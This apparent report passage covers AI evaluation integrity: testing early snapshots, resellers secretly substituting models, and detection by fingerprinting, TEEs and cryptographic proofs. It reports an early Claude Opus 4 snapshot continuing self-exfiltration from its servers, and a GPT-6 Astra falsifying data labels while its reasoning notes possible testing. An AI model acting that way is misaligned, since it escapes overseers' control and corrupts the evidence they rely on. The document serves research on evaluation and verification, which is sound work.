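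Anthropic printed the advice in the model's system card and explained why it had released Opus 4 anyway. It had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests and traced most of it to the snapshot being far too willing to follow harmful system prompts, a fault it hadn't yet dealt with when Apollo received the snapshot. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost".

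Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed that the final version would behave roughly like other released models, mainly because its own automated audits had covered similar scenarios. The audits are fair evidence that the model had improved, since Anthropic had studied both versions and had a plausible cause for the difference, but they are much weaker evidence of how much lower Apollo's numbers would have been. Apollo's tests might also have exposed a remaining problem that the audits missed.

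Another pre-release finding still applied to the released model. If a prompt told Opus 4 that it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would usually continue. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". By Anthropic's account, the other serious problem had mostly gone by release, but nobody could have told from tests of an early snapshot alone which of the two would remain.

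In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, Apollo's claim is unbound for anyone outside Anthropic. The system card attributes each finding to "the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot", but outsiders have no model name they can use to access it. They therefore can't repeat Apollo's tests or measure how much the final model differs from the snapshot.

### Testing early, testing late

The main argument for testing early snapshots is that the developer can still act on the results. Training a problem out of a model takes time, and evaluators often get very little time to find one. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, seven days before launch. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If a serious fault turned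 up in the final model on the sixth day of a seven-day test, the developer would have to delay the launch or release a model it knew to be faulty.

Misbehaviour may also be easier to see in early snapshots. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, and worried that later training could teach models to evade detection instead of behaving better. Apollo ran into this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. Because of this and the three-day testing period, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. An evaluator with snapshots from several stages of training could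 at least see whether the misbehaviour fell before or after the model's reasoning began to mention tests.

Results from an early snapshot may not hold for the released model, because the developer keeps changing the model and can make it worse as well as better. A developer may also be tempted to dismiss a bad result because it came from an old snapshot, while still quoting a good result from an equally old one. Even an honest company will probably do this sometimes, because people look harder for reasons to doubt bad news.

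The most direct way to close the gap is to rerun the early tests on the final model. OpenAI's arrangement for o3 allowed for this, with early checkpoints first and launch candidates later. The second round can be small if the first one found a common problem. If a model misbehaves in 36% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 20 runs is about 1 in 8,000, so 20 clean runs would be strong evidence of a real change. Rare behaviour needs far more runs. At Astra's rate of 0.17%, the behaviour would not appear in 1,000 repeat runs about 18% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure.

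If there is no time for a second round, the developer can run the evaluator's tests itself on both snapshots and publish the results side by side. It should also list what it changed between them, including training, system prompts and classifiers. A weight hash could prove that two snapshots are identical, but if they differ, it doesn't show how much their behaviour differs.

Evaluators can also test the public version after launch. But the public API doesn't normally include the unedited reasoning or a version without safeguards, so they can't repeat all their pre-release tests. A testing agreement could solve this by extending the special access for a few weeks after release. It could also settle in advance what the evaluator may publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked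 any based on non-public information.

### New weights under an assessed name

A model can also change after its assessment is published. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and the coding product Codex kept the previous one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) calls them the July and August versions. METR published its report on June 26, so its results don't cover the August version, even though it has the same name.

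OpenAI did assess the August model, and gave it the same risk ratings as the July one. But its disallowed-content tests compare the August model with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, not with July's Sol, so they don't show how the two models called GPT-5.6 Sol differ. OpenAI's cards also use the latest versions of older models for comparison, so an older model's score may differ from the one published at its launch.

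Developers don't always repeat every test, sometimes for a plausible reason. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on biology data. It tested the new model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity but relied on GPT-5.5's existing assessment for AI self-improvement, because the added data was unrelated to that subject. This argument is reasonable, and others can dispute it because OpenAI stated it openly. A short test of AI research skills would have made it stronger, since further training can have effects outside its subject.

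### What the rules require when a model changes

The European Union's AI Act is most explicit about changes to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. The rules are looser for developers of general-purpose models, who must keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it and reduce the risks.

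The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign voluntarily, goes into more detail. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, describing the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. They must update the report if a change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools and more computing per answer can all be changes of this kind. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. This would cover a case like the August GPT-5.6 Sol if the change were material, but the company is the first to judge whether it is. The public doesn't normally see the full report, so an outside checker may not learn which version the company assessed.

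California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. Their published safety frameworks must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

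SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but the duty to publish a justification applies to material changes in the developer's safety framework. This is narrower than Ristea and Mavroudis's summary, which says developers must disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system. The report's required contents also don't include which snapshot each evaluator received, so a developer could truthfully report that an outside group had tested its model without mentioning that the group had an early version.

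## Resellers that serve a different model

Some researchers use GPT-5 or Gemini through a reseller they know almost nothing about. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and the leading models are expensive for students, so unofficial services sell access to the same models without regional limits, often at a discount. Such a service forwards each request to another company's servers and returns the answer, but it could instead send the request to a cheaper model and still charge for the one the customer named.

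*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of these services, which it calls *shadow APIs*. The audit was carried out at the German research centre CISPA. The paper defines a shadow API as a service that sells access using its own credentials with the developer, gets around the developer's regional restrictions and doesn't publish where it sends requests. This excludes Microsoft's Azure, which sells OpenAI's models openly, and OpenRouter, which discloses its routes.

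### Seventeen services in 187 papers

To find shadow APIs, the researchers read the code published with papers from the ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024 conferences. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 had projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the web addresses of these shadow APIs, looked for new services in the code they found, and repeated the process until they found no more. In total, they found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which appeared in peer-reviewed venues.

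The 21 out of 92 is a better guide than the 187 to how common the practice was, because the 187 came from searching for known addresses. If a paper used one of these services, neither its readers nor its authors can be sure which model produced the results, though the paper isn't necessarily wrong. They may not be able to find out later either, because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

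### Scores through three resellers

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. They sent the same prompts with the same settings to each service and to the developers' official APIs, and ran every test three times. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from the official API, in percentage points.

| Tests | Service A | Service E | Service H |
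|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science, eight models | −9.8 | −2.6 | −6.5 |
| Medicine and law, three models | −17.0 | −15.7 | −14.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of the loss in medicine and law. It scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Its score on the legal questions fell by 40 to 43 points. Those two drops alone would lower a six-test average by more than 14 points. In mathematics, the worst results were at service A, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points on the AIME 2025 competition and DeepSeek-Reasoner lost 39.

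The safety results also differed, in both directions. One jailbreak, FlipAttack, reverses the characters of a harmful request. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 under this attack through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. Someone who tested it through a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk. A model that can't decode reversed text also won't give a harmful answer, so the lower score doesn't mean the resellers' version had better safety training.

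The increases in harmfulness were much smaller. Under another attack, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through the official API, a difference of about two fully harmful answers on 100 requests.

### How LLMmap recognises a model

To find out which models were answering, the researchers used LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently but that one model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt or temperature. Questions about the model itself, such as the size of its training set, work well because even false answers tend to differ between models. Asking a model for its name is unreliable. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4.

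An embedding model then turns each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In the reproduction described in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), each text becomes 1,024 numbers, and a trained network condenses all eight questions and answers into a fingerprint of 384 numbers. LLMmap compares this fingerprint with those stored for known models and selects the model with the closest match. Another version of the tool, a classifier, chooses directly from a fixed list. With 42 model versions on the list, it identified the correct one more than 95% of the time.

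Suppose a fingerprint had only two numbers, and the library held model P at (1, 2) and model Q at (5, 5). A service with the fingerprint (4, 6) is at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ from P and $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$ from Q, so LLMmap identifies it as Q. Now suppose the service runs a model that isn't in the library and has the fingerprint (9, 9). It is 10.6 from P and 5.7 from Q, so LLMmap identifies it as Q again. Only the large distance suggests that something is wrong. The CISPA audit therefore also marked an endpoint as deviating if LLMmap identified the claimed model but the distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

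Small changes to a model cause two kinds of fingerprinting error. Further training can move a model's fingerprint away from the original's. When *Beyond QA Matching* used LLMmap to match 22 further-trained models to the ones they came from, the first choice was right for only five. In other cases the fingerprint barely changes, so a cheaper version passes as the original. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that LLMmap's AUC was 0.58 for separating original models from their quantized versions and 0.49 for separating them from further-trained versions, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

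### Eleven failures among 24 endpoints

LLMmap named the wrong model for 11 of the 24 endpoints in the audit, or 45.83%. Another three, or 12.50%, matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. These are the 11 failures:

| Model sold | Service | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 |
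| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues take a different score to show only that an endpoint doesn't behave like the official one. They call it evidence of substitution when the endpoint's fingerprint matches a particular other model, and a "deceptive model claim" when a service sells an endpoint under one name and its fingerprint matches another. Even then, they don't claim to know what the operator intended. They didn't contact the operators, because doing so might have changed what the endpoints served.

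The evidence also varies widely in strength across the 11 cases. Only four matched a model from another company. Two matched a larger, more expensive model than the one the customer paid for. A reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model, so LLMmap may have confused two models from the same family.

The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is especially doubtful. GLM-4-9B is an open model with only 9 billion weights, yet the "GPT-5" sold by services A and E scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.33% on that competition, while GPT-5 solves most of it. The researchers suggest that a substitute can score close to the real model on standard tests, but that is unlikely when the gap in ability is this large. The fingerprint distances of 20.9 and 23.5 also suggest a poor match, since the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from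 its own stored fingerprint. The services may have sent different requests to different models, or served GPT-5 in a configuration that LLMmap's library didn't contain.

Other cases rest on several kinds of evidence. At service A, the model sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without lengthy reasoning. It also lost 39 points on AIME, and its answers differed from the official ones under Model Equality Testing. At service H, the model sold as GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, its AIME score fell sharply, and its answers also differed under Model Equality Testing. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini. Across all 24 endpoints, price didn't predict how much accuracy a customer lost, though 24 is a small sample for detecting such a link.

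The collapse of Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical questions isn't among the 11 failures because LLMmap identified the right model at all three services. The researchers guess that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Less reasoning should also have changed its AIME answers, but Model Equality Testing found no difference at any of the three services, though 30 questions make this a weak test. The three services also agreed with Google's API on almost exactly the same share of MedQA questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%, so they may have shared a supplier or a software fault. Anyone testing through any of them would have measured a score 47 points too low, even though the model was probably the right one.

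The researchers tried both identity tests on six endpoints they had set up, three serving the named model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, about one of 24 genuine endpoints would fail, so chance can't explain 11 failures. But a service that runs the named model with a hidden system prompt could fail more often than this trial suggests.

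### When only some requests go elsewhere

A reseller can make substitution harder to detect by sending only a share of requests to the cheaper model. If the share is 5% and the choice is random, the chance of getting at least one answer from the substitute in $n$ requests is

$$1-0.95^{\,n}$$

If a reseller sends 5% of requests to a substitute model, a checker needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of reaching the substitute at least once. The checker also has to recognise the substitute's answer. If only half of the substitute's answers look unlike the real model's, 2.5% of all answers are recognisable, and the checker needs 119 requests. If the real model also gives a suspicious-looking answer 1% of the time, 119 requests to an honest service have a 70% chance of producing at least one. The checker must then count the suspicious answers and test whether there are more than the real model would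 be likely to give.

| What the checker wants, with a 95% chance | Requests at a 5% share |
|---|---|
| At least one answer from the substitute | 59 |
| At least one recognisable answer, if half are recognisable | 119 |
| A count high enough to rule out an honest service, if 1% of its answers look suspicious | about 420 |

The last row keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%. The number of requests needed to detect a substitute grows as its share of requests falls, and it grows faster the better the substitute imitates the real model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that halving the share roughly doubles the number if the substitute gives some answers that the real model almost never gives, and quadruples it if the two models' answers overlap heavily.

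If a substitute model answers 5% of requests, it can change an average score on single questions by at most 5 points, so it matters less to someone checking the model than to a customer who is paying for every request. In a test of agents, though, almost every task that takes 100 requests would include at least one answer from the substitute.

### Separating substitution from a change of settings

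A strict comparison will flag an honest host that uses a different temperature or adds a system prompt. Four methods published between July and November 2026 deal with this problem or with partial substitution. They differ mainly in what the checker needs to compare against.

API-TAIL, from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, requires the claimed model's weights. The checker runs the model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer is:

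$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's distribution at that point. If an answer's expected total surprise is 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and its actual total is 58, then $z = (58 - 40)/5 = 3.6$.

A higher temperature makes all of a host's answers more surprising, whereas a reseller that uses a different model for 10% of answers affects only those. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores balance out around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a limit set by trying 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For 200 answers, the limit was between 5 and 8.

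When a substitute model supplies 5% of the answers, it produces only about ten of the 200, so most of those ten have to stand out for the test to detect it. Across 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and request type, API-TAIL's chance of detecting a 5% share ranged from 0% to 96%, with a median of 55%. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, the test detected it no more than 7% of the time, even when it supplied 25% of the answers.

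*Distributional fingerprint auditing*, from Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, requires only a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's API. It asks five simple questions, such as choosing a number or colour at random, 50 times each. Models have favourites, so the pattern of choices helps identify them. A chi-squared test compares the choices for each question with 1,000 stored answers from the trusted endpoint, and the method combines the five p-values:

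$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\arctan T$$

If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. A strong result on one question is therefore enough, even if the other four give no evidence of a difference.

This test clearly separated all 240 pairings of 16 models when the substitute answered every request. The researchers used only simulations to check how well the test estimates the share of requests a substitute answers. With 250 requests, estimates of a 50% share were typically off by about 6 percentage points. The test is also sensitive to settings. It flagged a DeepSeek endpoint that served the correct model at least 99% of the time when a system prompt asked for direct answers or a particular format.

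Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, prompts a model for short random strings of digits or coin flips and scores how unusual each would be for the claimed model. A small trial beforehand estimates how many requests the audit will need. When the researchers mixed real answers from two models, with 30% coming from the substitute, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time with 80 requests. The 85% figure excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart. IRIS also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between hosts of the same open model. The researchers attribute these differences to quantization and serving software.

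Lu and colleagues designed CertClaim for coding agents, where the host often controls the system prompt and reasoning mode. The checker lists the configurations the host is allowed to use, typically six to nine, and runs the real model in each. CertClaim rejects the host's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence, which includes how the agent works through coding tasks and how it answers separate probes. Matching each piece of evidence to its own best configuration would be more lenient, because a substitute could pass by resembling the real model in one configuration on one measure and in a different configuration on another.

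| Method | What the checker needs | Size and cost of one audit | False alarms | Detection of partial substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | The model's weights | 200 requests; under $0.16 plus 2–8 minutes on a GPU | At most 6.9% at 26 ordinary honest endpoints | 10% share: at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | A trusted endpoint | 250 requests; $0.003–0.048 | Set at 5%, but up to 100% if settings change | Simulated estimates of the share only |
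| IRIS | A trusted endpoint and answers from likely substitutes | 80 requests in the main trial | 1.7% | 30% share: 85%, without the hardest pairs |
| CertClaim | The weights or the developer's API, in every permitted configuration | Three coding tasks, each run in two versions, plus probes | Consistent with 5% in all 18 trials | 25–30% share: 71–100% |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because the substitutes and shares differ. The clearest direct comparison is from Lu and colleagues, who ran CertClaim, IRIS and several older methods on the same 18 trials. CertClaim had an average AUC of 0.992, and none of the others exceeded 0.77. When an honest host of Qwen3.5-27B switched reasoning off, both IRIS and Model Equality Testing rejected it every time. More data makes such false accusations more likely, because a larger sample shows more clearly that the settings differ.

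CertClaim's tolerance depends on the checker's list of accepted configurations, and an honest host can fail if its configuration isn't listed. Lu and colleagues allowed 8-bit versions of some models and treated 4-bit versions as substitutes, but another checker might choose differently. CertClaim was also weak at detecting models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model.

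Someone trying to reproduce a score still needs to know about changes that CertClaim tolerates, such as switching reasoning off, so using both a strict test and a tolerant one would help. If the endpoint fails only the strict test, they should ask about the endpoint's settings before suspecting that it serves a different model.

### Evading the tests

As with Model Equality Testing, a reseller could recognise repeated requests for a random number and send them to the real model. When Lu and colleagues simulated a host that did this with half of one set of probes, CertClaim's detection rate for a 4-bit version fell to 15%. Audits that use coding tasks can also be recognised. Given ten leaked audits, a simple classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits made from artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits made from real software issues. API-TAIL is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary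 prompts, once each. A checker who has the model's weights could apply it to the same answers that are graded in the evaluation.

Behavioural fingerprints can also be imitated, so a match doesn't prove identity. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose adding a secret watermark to the reasoning summaries that some models show users. The auditor sets up the watermark with the host in advance and later uses a secret key to check for it in the summary's word choice. This requires the host's cooperation, which an unofficial reseller is unlikely to give. It also checks only the summary, so a different model could still have written the answer.

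Given these limits, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend using the official API wherever possible. Researchers who can't should test the reseller before the study and throughout it, because the reseller can change models at any time. They should also publish the reseller's web address, the dates of access and the raw responses. For researchers in restricted regions, the auditors suggest working with coauthors elsewhere who can run the official queries.

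## Weight hashes, protected hardware and cryptographic proofs

A host can defeat almost any test of its outputs by answering the test's prompts with the real model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined this evasion and two simpler ones. Tests of the text often couldn't distinguish a quantized copy from the original, and benchmark scores were little help. The tests also worked poorly when a host sent only a random share of requests to another model.

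The revised version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". It includes methods that use logprobs, because ordinary variation between machines can hide a substitution. That is too strong as a general claim. Chauvin and colleagues detected a single step of fine-tuning from logprobs, although they compared an endpoint with its own earlier outputs rather than with a copy on other hardware. Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based test to catch quantized and fine-tuned variants. But all these methods need a trustworthy reference, and there may be none for a closed model that outsiders can first access on launch day.

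Cai and colleagues recommend getting evidence from inside the host's machines instead, using a *trusted execution environment* (TEE). The hardware isolates and encrypts this part of the computer, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs there. Cai and colleagues tested this approach and found that it reduced performance only modestly.

### Hashing a model

A TEE can report which weights it loaded, and it does so by giving their hash. Developers store a large model in many files, called shards. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 GB, which might be 32 shards. The developer runs each shard through a hash function such as SHA-256, which returns 32 bytes however large the file is. It then joins these hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left. With four shards, the last hash, called the root, is

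$$\text{root}=H\big(H(h_1\,\|\,h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3\,\|\,h_4)\big)$$

Here $h_1$ is the hash of the first shard, and $\|$ means writing one hash after another. In this structure, called a Merkle tree, changing one bit of shard 3 changes $h_3$, the hash above it and the root.

The tree lets a checker verify one part of the model without seeing the rest. To show that shard 3 belongs to the root, the developer provides the shard, $h_4$ and $H(h_1\,\|\,h_2)$. The checker hashes the shard, combines the result with the other two hashes and compares the final hash with the root. For a model with 32 shards, the checker needs five extra hashes, or 160 bytes.

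The developer should publish the root before any testing starts. If it waits for the results, it can test five snapshots and publish the root of whichever scored best. Once it has published a root, it can't pass off other weights as the ones it hashed, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Recording the root in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed shows when it was published. The root doesn't reveal the weights, so the developer of a closed model can publish it too.

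In model signing, the developer signs the root hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the hash came from that developer and not from someone who uploaded an altered copy. The signature doesn't show which model a host is running.

If two roots match, the files are identical, but roots can differ even when the weights are the same. For example, the 16-bit format BF16 stores 1.5 as the hexadecimal digits 3FC0, while the 32-bit format stores it as 3FC00000, so the files and their hashes differ. Dividing the model into 16 shards instead of 32, or editing a comment in a file's header, also changes the root. A developer can avoid these mismatches by hashing the numbers themselves in an agreed order and format.

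Quantization changes the weights, so a host that openly serves an 8-bit version will never match the 16-bit root. The developer could publish a root for each official quantized version. It could also publish the conversion program, so that anyone with the original weights can repeat the conversion and compare the result. This works only if the program always produces the same bits.

Even a perfect match doesn't show which weights produced an API's answers, which is what someone testing the API most needs to know. A host can keep the right files on a disk and use others to answer requests. A checker who visited the data centre and hashed that disk would learn only what was stored on it. The root also covers only the weights, so a safeguard like the hidden one in Claude Fable 5 could alter answers without changing the root.

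### How attestation connects weights to answers

A chip that supports TEEs holds a private signing key that the machine's owner can't extract. When the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and the software image it loads. On request, it signs these hashes and any data the software inside supplies. The signed report is an *attestation*, and a checker verifies it with the chip vendor's public key.

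The hardware measures the software present at startup, but the weights are usually loaded later. The software therefore has to hash the weights and add the result to the report, and the checker needs a way to confirm that it does this correctly. The usual solution is to publish the source code with a *reproducible build*, which produces exactly the same image every time. The checker can then read the code, build the image and compare its hash with the one in the report.

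To connect a report to a particular answer, the software creates a new key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key in the report. A user encrypts a prompt with that key, so only the attested software can read it. A safety classifier outside the TEE can't read the prompt, so the developer has to run it inside, where the report covers it.

Ristea and Mavroudis compare an attestation to a content hash because any change to the attested configuration produces a different report. That may be too strict to be useful. They counted 129 backend labels for `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in two months. If each had been a hardware measurement, a checker would have had to accept or reject 129 reports. A report with separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, classifiers and serving software would be easier to use, because a new GPU driver would change only one hash and the checker could see that the weights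 had stayed the same.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer won't show its weights to the auditor. The auditor won't show the test questions to the developer, which could train the model on them. The system has three stages:

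1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer encrypts the weights and sends them to a TEE that quantizes them. This TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. For the audit, the developer and the auditor each check a new TEE's attestation and then send it their encrypted files. The TEE runs the tests and publishes an overall score, with a signed record of the model and test hashes, in a public log.
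3. When the model is in use, another TEE fetches these records and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, prompt, answer and audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer can show this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

According to the text, the second stage binds the score to the hashes, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the score separately. Anyone who builds the system should include the score in the signed data, or someone could alter it afterwards.

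The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE that runs models on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price of 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
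| No TEE, 8 cores, 4-bit weights | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No TEE, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the paper's own prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure belongs to the second row. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. The protection itself slowed the model by about 10%, and the TEE needed a larger machine, which doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU version to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected inference.

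Model size was a harder limit. According to Schnabl and colleagues, protected GPUs couldn't be combined in mid-2025, so a model had to fit on one. That ruled out the largest models unless the developer quantized them heavily. The signed statement from the first stage proves that the quantized model came from the original, but not that an audit of the quantized model is a good guide to the original, although the paper presents the first stage as a way to persuade people of this. The 4-bit version scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version. The researchers attribute this to differences in precision and in context size, which is how much text the model can take in at once. Precision may be the smaller cause, since a separate comparison that left out unreadable answers gave 56.2% for 4-bit weights and 57.5% for 8-bit ones.

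All parties also have to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. They can repeat the audit on chips from several vendors and choose which attestation to believe. But each repetition puts the weights and questions on another chip, and one compromised chip could leak them.

Researchers have broken TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks, including BadRAM, which manipulates memory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* warns against both treating TEEs as a cure for all trust problems and dismissing them because of their flaws. In a dispute over a test score, the consequences of a break depend on what leaks. If the test questions leak, the auditor needs new ones, but the published score is still correct. If a chip's signing key leaks, whoever has it can sign a false report. Reports identify the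 firmware version, so a checker can reject reports from versions with known flaws.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that outsiders can already inspect Apple's Private Cloud Compute in a similar way. In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis still described attestation as something that hosts of models sold through APIs could adopt. The most detailed identifier they found in use was OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, which customers have to take on trust.

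### Proving the calculation itself

A *zero-knowledge proof* replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is the weights $W$, and the host proves that it knows some $W$ for which

$$H(W)=h\quad\text{and}\quad f(x,W)=y$$

where $h$ is the published hash, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer and $f$ the model's calculation. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. Their software converts a model into a long list of simple equations and proves that all of them hold. The developer makes one proof for every test question and publishes the proofs together with the score.

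A published score with such proofs shows that some model can achieve it, but not that this model is the one on sale. South and colleagues therefore let a customer send back an answer later and challenge the host to prove that the weights with the same hash produced it. The host can answer customers immediately and make proofs only for the answers they challenge. Random challenges can also catch a host that uses a substitute model for only some requests. Unlike with behavioural fingerprints, the checker doesn't have to recognise the substitute's answers, because the host fails to produce a proof for them.

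Challenges are harder to apply to a chatbot. At temperature 1, a model could produce almost any text, so proving that the weights could have produced an answer is weak evidence that they did. The host also has to commit in advance to the random numbers it uses to choose tokens. The proofs tolerate small errors because the software rounds the model's numbers to fit them into equations.

The proofs took so much time and storage that South and colleagues could only use tiny models. For a language model with 250,000 weights, a proof took 46 minutes to make and 2.7 seconds to check, and it needed a 219 GB key file. Each token requires its own proof, so a 100-token answer would take 77 hours to prove unless several machines shared the work.

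zkLLM, also from 2024, reached 13 billion weights. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, report that it takes 986 seconds to make a proof for one token and 803 seconds to check it, so that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove. This is almost certainly a misreading. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on a model with 7 billion weights and measured 388 seconds to prove a whole run and 2.36 seconds to check it. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time for the 13-billion-weight model as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token. That is 0.39 seconds per token, and at this rate 803 seconds would cover about 2,045 tokens. The 803 seconds is therefore probably the time to *prove* a text of 2,048 tokens, a standard length. A 2,000-token answer would take about 13 minutes.

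The newest systems are much faster. *Sable*, from November 2026, needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight per token for a model with 32 billion weights, or roughly 31 to 48 seconds for 2,000 tokens. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU. *Sable* doesn't keep the weights secret yet, so it wouldn't suit a closed model. FlashProve does keep them secret and, according to *Sable*, takes 0.56 picoseconds per weight per token on a much larger model, counting only the weights used for each token.

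Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight and token. A GPU that does $10^{15}$ operations a second needs 0.002 picoseconds for those two operations, so even if real GPUs reach less than half that speed, proving an answer takes on the order of a hundred times as long as generating it. A host could do that for an occasional challenge but not for every request.

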